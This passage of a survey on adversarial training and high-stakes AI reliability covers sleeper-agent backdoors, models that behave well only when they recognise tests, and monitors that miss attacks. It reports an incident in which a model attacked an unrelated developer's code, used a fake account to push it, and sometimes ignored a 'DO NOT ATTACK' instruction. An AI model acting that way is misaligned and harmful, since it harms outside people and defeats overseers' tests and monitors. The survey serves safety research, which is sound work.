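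The robustness gained from training with embedding perturbations still carried over to text attacks. One text attack succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained with R2D2, but on only 10% against a comparable model trained with embedding perturbations. A version of the small model Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained one model without the perturbations, its robustness did not improve, so the perturbations themselves matter.

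*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation of the transfer to text, based on linear transformers, a much simplified kind of language model. It derives a bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and the bound falls as the radius of the embedding ball grows. The theory does not give a bound for real language models.

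The training also taught the models to react to how a request was phrased. The harmful requests in the data were commands, and the models tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests when worded as polite questions. This happened with harmless requests too. For example, the R2D2 model refused a command to tell a story.

### Perturbing internal activations

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, by Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), lets the attacker make bounded changes to the activations inside the network, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. No real attacker is expected to do this. The hope is that a small change there will set off a harmful behavior whose trigger in ordinary text would be very hard to find.

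Casper and colleagues call this a relaxation of the search over inputs, since activations can take values that no real input produces. As with the relaxations in certified methods, a bound proved for the ball would cover real prompts only if the ball contained their activations. The gradient search that Casper and colleagues use does not prove such a bound, and they acknowledge that the size of the ball is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

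They tested the method on trojans, also called backdoors, behaviors that someone plants in a model to be set off by a particular trigger. On the language model Llama-2-7B, perturbing activations removed the same trojans better than perturbing embeddings with one dataset and worse with another. In some runs, both methods entrenched a trojan more deeply, as did training with random perturbations.

Hubinger and colleagues had reported a similar failure earlier in 2024. They built a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor instead of removing it.

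The minimax objective helps explain how adversarial training can hide a planted behavior. The outer step lowers the loss only on prompts that the attack finds. If none of these prompts contains the behavior's trigger, a model that misbehaves only when the trigger is present has a low loss on them. Its worst-case loss over all prompts is as high as before, and ordinary testing is now less likely to reveal the problem.

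Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack on activations more specific by having it push the model toward a particular harmful response. On Llama-3-8B, the most successful of six attacks worked 48.8% of the time before training and 6.8% afterward. They also removed several backdoors without using the triggers and suggested that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. But Casper and colleagues had mixed results, so success on a few backdoors does not show that the method works in general.

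### New attacks on trained models

A low success rate against known attacks can be very misleading. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. For Llama-3-8B, the success rates were:

| Training | Best of four attacks | Fifth attack | Any of the five |
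|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| Activation perturbations | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT (their method) | 8% | 32% | 36% |

MixAT combines embedding perturbations with text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to that of embedding perturbations alone. MixAT would have looked almost completely robust if tested against only the first four attacks, but the fifth succeeded on 77% of requests.

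Hu and colleagues blame the training data, which cover too little of ordinary language. Searching near each training prompt does not reveal a weakness to a translation or a very different wording. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a text generator to write many natural prompts for each kind of harm and then perturbs the embeddings. Both parts are necessary, and without the perturbations the five attacks together broke 88% of requests. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the combined success rate to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT.

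The comparison favors DAT, however, because the fifth attack uses the same technique that generated DAT's training prompts. The test requests came from a different collection, but DAT had trained on similar attacks and the other methods had not. The 36% may therefore be a poor guide to how DAT would do against a new attack. DAT also lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score on harmless requests from 0.66 to 0.46, about as low as with the earlier adversarial training methods.

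Hu and colleagues also set ε, the limit on embedding perturbations, to infinity. The perturbation set is then the whole embedding space, and only the number of search steps limits the attacker in training. The points that a short search reaches bear little relation to the formal maximum over that space, and changing the search algorithm would change the effective threat model.

They prove that if the robust loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of d on a scale from 0 to 1, then the robust losses on the two kinds of prompts differ by at most 2Md. With M = 10 and d = 0.1, the difference could be as large as 2. Calculating d would require knowing the true distribution of harmful requests, which is what the generator is supposed to approximate.

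The strength of the inner attack matters for text as it does for images. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes adversarial training of spam classifiers based on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The goal was to reduce the success rate of a strong attack to 10%. Larger models reached this goal with less extra computation relative to their original training. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached it.

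### Training on cases like the test

Language models can fail even when no one is attacking them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests them in fictional situations where an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The input in these tests is a whole sequence of events. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar situations in which the agent behaves well. This resembles training against a known attack, but it is not full adversarial training because it does not search for the worst case.

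| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations like the test almost eliminated misbehavior on the test, but it did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero after this training, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those it was trained on.

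Broader training generalized better. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses what to do, but training on this data improved the test score as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like data. It also gave the best overall result in the audit. Most of the improvement depended on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

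In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results are encouraging because the training data differ so much from the tests. But the broader training has no stated perturbation set, so we cannot say which situations its benefits should cover. The audits also sample only a finite number of situations. Kutasov and colleagues write that a 0% rate on their current tests does not guarantee safety in all situations, and that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions. They worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

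### Certificates for text

Most certificates for text apply to classifiers and cover a limited number of word changes. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius d for a sentence, meaning that the classifier's answer stays the same if someone replaces at most d words. For a 20-word sentence with d = 2 and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the certificate covers about 170 billion variants, too many to test. It does not cover a paraphrase that changes five words, which is more than d, or one that adds a word, because the definition compares sentences position by position.

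Even a small radius can include edits that change the meaning. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word, so a film-review classifier with a valid certificate at d = 1 must misclassify one of them. The same problem arose for images with the edited MNIST digits.

*CertMoE* (2026) extends certificates to classification with mixture-of-experts language models, which send each input through only some of their parts. The paper states that its results do not show robustness to arbitrary text attacks. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance under variations in format and wording, but allows some variants to fail, up to a set failure ratio (0.1 in its experiments). An attacker would look for the variants that fail.

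Certifying a whole generated response is harder because changing one token affects the probabilities of all later ones. A certificate for the tenth token usually assumes that the first nine stay the same, so it no longer applies if an attacker can change the third. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, treats this dependence as the main difficulty.

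One could certify every token in turn, but if each certificate is statistical and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a 200-token response could be as high as 20%. The certificates would also prove only that the response stays exactly the same, which is much stricter than safety requires, since most rewordings of a harmless answer are also harmless. Proving that every possible response is harmless would require a formal definition of harm, which researchers do not have.

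## Why the gap matters when one failure is too many

Adversarial training proves very little, and this matters more when a single failure can do more harm. A photo app that mislabels one picture in a thousand is still useful, because the user can correct the label. A system that runs a power station, or an AI agent with access to other people's computers, might do lasting damage the first time it fails. Some AI safety researchers argue that a low measured failure rate is not enough for systems like these.

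### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that some failures cannot be undone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the opposite case in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), where no single decision matters much. Developers can then train a model on the decisions that come up in practice, and only its average performance counts. When the model starts to behave badly, they collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Retraining comes too late if one decision can do permanent damage.

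Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, follows Christiano in asking only that a model always behave "acceptably", which allows for honest mistakes and for doing nothing useful. In minimax terms, the loss is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 for any other, and its maximum over all the situations the model might meet must be 0. Redwood Research pursued a small-scale version of this goal with its injury classifier. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, the project's lead author, presents avoiding catastrophes as one of the two main parts of alignment, along with judging whether an AI system's actions are good.

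A capable system also meets a great many inputs, and they are not a random sample. Attackers choose some of them, and an agent's own actions lead it to others. For example, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods. When these failed, it concluded that the target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and searched there for related projects. It then attacked a project that no test designer had picked as an input and whose developer had nothing to do with the exercise.

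The last premise is that testing covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. If all three premises hold, a model can pass every test and still cause a catastrophe in use.

One reply is that models will become robust as they become more capable. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that superhuman game-playing systems were still highly vulnerable to attack, so worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance. The premise about irreversible failures is easier to challenge, because designers can partly control how much damage one action can do by limiting what the system can reach.

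### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
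|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. Even the last row is not very reassuring when one failure is too many, because at a rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is 63%. Showing that this chance is below 1% would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

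Hubinger does a similar calculation with Bayesian statistics. If all failure rates were equally likely before testing, the probability of at least one failure in m uses after n clean tests is

m / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is about 50%. To keep that chance at 1%, the developer could allow only 101 uses. Treating all failure rates as equally likely is arguably too pessimistic for a carefully trained model, but any particular alternative is hard to justify. The formula gives a low chance of failure only if the model faces far fewer situations in use than in testing, and companies deploy AI in far more situations than they test.

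Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations with 100 rewordings each, and the model always treats rewordings alike, they provide only as much evidence as 100 tests. The upper limit is then 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

Attackers make rare failures more likely. Suppose one random prompt in a billion causes a failure. Ten thousand random tests would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. But an attacker doesn't search at random, and once someone finds and publishes such a prompt, anyone can send it. The failure rate then depends on how many people want to cause the failure, which the tests didn't measure.

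### Inputs that training cannot produce

More computing time often helps an inner attack, but some failures may be practically out of its reach. Hubinger gives an example due to Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes from a public factoring contest, and nobody had published its factors when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but an attack would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behavior during training. If someone publishes the factors years later, the deployed model will receive them as input.

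The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. A simpler example is a model that behaves badly only after seeing convincing evidence of a later year, since it may never see such evidence in training. As with the backdoors in the previous section, the attack loss can stay low however long training runs, even though the worst-case loss is high.

Christiano's proposal is to let the attacker describe an input instead of producing it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is one, and writing it requires no factoring. It has to meet two conditions:

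- A good model can still behave acceptably on every permitted description.
- If some description leads to unacceptable behavior, the attacker can find one easily.

The first condition rules out descriptions such as "an input that makes the model do something terrible", which no model could pass. Hubinger replaces this restriction with a weighting by probability. The risk in deployment is then roughly the highest value, over all descriptions, of

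P(description fits an input in use) × P(unacceptable behavior, given that it fits)

If the factors have a 1% chance of occurring and the model would certainly misbehave when they do, the chance of misbehavior from those factors is 1%. A description that will almost certainly never come true adds almost nothing to the total chance of misbehavior.

The second probability is the difficult one to estimate. An overseer can't run the model on inputs that nobody can write, and would have to work out from the model's internals what it would do on them. Hubinger relies on tools for understanding those internals, which would have to work even on a model that was trying to mislead its overseer. Latent adversarial training, described in the previous section, relaxes the attack in a related way by perturbing activations, but it does not estimate these probabilities.

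### Models that can tell a test from real use

A model could also misbehave at random, so rarely that tests are unlikely to catch it. Hubinger considers a deceptive model whose goal is to misbehave at least once in deployment without first being caught in training. With 10,000 training steps and a billion uses in deployment, its best strategy is to misbehave about once in every 87 million uses, at random. At that rate, it has a 99.99% chance of getting through training undetected and is nearly certain to misbehave at least once in deployment.

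If the model can recognize tests, they can miss its failures for reasons other than chance. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, while the rate in real use is 1%. If it recognized every test, the measured rate would be zero, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for such effects at AISI after the July incident. They created 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Another AI model simulated the surroundings, so nothing reached the real internet. The GPT models in this table are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's:

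| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given in runs where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
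| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zero results mean different things. GPT-5.5 never attacked in 500 runs, which would limit its failure rate to 0.6% if the runs were independent. But it mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. Its 300 clean runs would put an upper limit of 1% on its attack rate, or 3% if repeated runs of the same exercise add no information. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while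 AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the test. Both explanations could be true, and attack rates from tests that models can recognize cannot distinguish their effects.

Recognizing a simulation can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, so its 32% could be too high, though the attacks still violated its instructions.

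In the real incident, Mythos 5 made the opposite error and treated a real person as part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the moment before the attack, using the summary that the model keeps of its earlier work during a long task. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary indicating that the developer was a real, unrelated person. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

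Yet when they stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models showed the same mismatch, though in three of them it shrank or vanished when they were asked only whether the developer was real. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong, in training or testing, may therefore reveal little about what it does during a difficult task.

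A tendency to mistake real use for a simulation would matter outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which 0.76% of internal traffic from real use showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. At that rate, a billion uses would include 7.6 million such cases. Most would presumably be harmless, but a model that is less careful in simulations would be less careful in all of them.

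We can't estimate from these experiments how often models attack people in ordinary use. They cover only hacking exercises, and the analysis relies heavily on the reasoning that models write down, which may not reflect what drives their behavior. AISI also chose permissive conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of 43 original runs with Mythos 5, all with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Tests of this kind can overstate the danger in normal use, although tests that models can recognize as tests can understate it.

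### Proofs about whole systems

A proof avoids the arithmetic of sampling because it covers every input in a set at once, including inputs that no tester could produce. Certificates for image classifiers do this for small changes to one picture. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to do it for the effects of a whole AI system. Their framework has three parts:

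- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For a program that controls the valves of a pressure tank, the world model consists of equations for flow and pressure, and the specification is a maximum pressure. The verifier proves that no sequence of sensor readings leads the program to let the pressure exceed that maximum. The proof does not depend on how the program makes decisions or whether it can detect a test.

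The usual objection is that the world is too complicated to specify. An agent that sends emails affects people, and nobody has equations for how people react. "Harm no one" has no agreed mathematical definition. Any error in the world model limits what a proof can guarantee. If there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important, a proof that the probability of failure is one in a billion still leaves a risk of up to about 2%.

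Supporters can answer that a specification can be a stricter rule that is easy to state, rather than a description of everything people care about. For the AISI exercise, "no data leaves the test network" would have been enough to protect the developer, without defining who counts as a real person. But strict rules also limit what the system can do. An agent that may never contact the outside world cannot book a flight, so such rules suit narrow tasks much better than general assistants.

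The verifier is a further obstacle, because present verifiers cannot certify most predictions of ordinary adversarially trained image networks with seven layers, and the leading AI models are many times larger. A proof about a whole system might avoid this problem by relying on a small, simple program that checks each proposed action, instead of analyzing the large model. But that program has to predict what the action will do, which brings back the problem of the world model.

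### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Estimating failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to detect is a more modest aim than proof, but it goes further than a clean test record. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods for doing this on small language models, with a known distribution of inputs and a specific rare output.

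Importance sampling draws rare inputs more often and then reweights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model fails only if three particular words appear in fixed places, each independently with probability 1 in 1,000. The failure rate is one in a billion, so 10,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no failure. If we instead draw inputs in which each word appears half the time, one sample in eight fails on average. Each failure is weighted by (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion, so the expected estimate is an eighth of that, which equals the true failure rate of one in a billion.

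The method works only if the altered sampling includes the inputs that cause failures. If a different trigger has a probability of one in ten million and the new samples never include it, the estimate is about 100 times too low. Neither the altered sampling nor an inner attack would find a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

Other methods estimate the probability of a failure without needing an example of one. They record the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fit a simple distribution to them and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. This could in principle detect a failure that nobody can trigger, but it assumes that the distribution is still accurate far from the data it was fitted to.

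Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling generally did better than activation methods. On one model, guessing the same probability every time had an average error score of 6.47, where lower is better. The best activation method scored 3.82 and the best importance-sampling method 2.22. But results varied a lot between kinds of input. On another model, the same importance-sampling method scored 6.80 on strings of hexadecimal characters, little better than the constant guess's 8.05. The true probabilities were known in these experiments, but they would not be for a deployed model, so nobody could tell whether the method was working well or poorly.

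They also explain how such estimates could extend adversarial training. Training would lower the estimated probability of failure, including failures nobody has found, instead of the loss on failures that an attack has found. But an optimizer may exploit errors in the estimate, much as training against a weak attack can make that attack fail without making the model robust. A low estimate would therefore be weaker evidence that failures are rare if the model had been trained to lower it.

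In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model's answer to each test query would show a particular bad behavior, even if no sampled answer did. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, 10 million queries will include one with a 10% chance of the bad behavior.

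Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is a 100,000-fold increase, well beyond that range. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if attackers adapt or the model behaves differently when tested. Within those limits, the forecast can warn of a failure that ordinary testing would miss, but a reassuring forecast doesn't rule out failures on new kinds of input.

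### Several safeguards at once

Developers can also accept that the model will sometimes fail and add other safeguards around it, such as filters, monitors and limits on access. If three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, all three miss only one in a million. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 has some feature that defeats all three, the combined miss rate is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Testing each safeguard alone would show the same 1% miss rate in both cases. To confirm the one-in-a-million rate, a developer would need to test the whole system about three million times without a miss.

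Correlated failure is a realistic concern because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning being sound. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that, in a separate incident, its monitor would probably not have flagged an attack by Mythos 5, because the model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were harmless. The same faulty reasoning had led to the attack.

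Safeguards that do not rely on the model's reasoning are less likely to fail when that reasoning fails. In the July incident, XenoSpectrum reports, an outside developer read the submitted code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 used a fake account to argue that the code was safe, but nobody approved it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm, and that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

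Limiting the damage from each failure brings a system closer to Christiano's low-stakes case and can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Under Hubinger's assumptions, after 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses is 9.1%. If only a second failure would be catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe is 0.8%. This calculation again assumes that failures are independent. If many copies of a model meet the same trigger on the same day, a second failure may happen before anyone has responded to the first.

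### What unproved robustness is worth

Adversarial training is still useful for high-stakes systems. If it reduces a failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000, a billion uses produce 30,000 failures instead of 300,000. Using no defense until one is proven to work would mean ten times as many failures in the meantime.

It also makes attacks take more effort, as it did for the contractors who needed about twice as long to fool Redwood's classifier. The extra effort matters most in combination with other safeguards. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 0.1% chance of getting the attacker caught and banned. The attacker then succeeds before being caught about half the time. If adversarial training reduces the chance of success to 0.01%, that falls to about 9%. This benefit disappears if attackers can practice on their own copy of the model, where nobody can catch them,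 or can reuse an attack someone else has published.

A certificate is reliable for the property it covers, but that property may not be the one that matters, and the word "proved" can make people less careful about what it doesn't cover.

The July incident shows how large this mismatch can be. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 used an internet connection that the test deliberately provided; it did not break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Even a correct proof that no model could escape the sandbox would not have prevented the attack on the developer's project.
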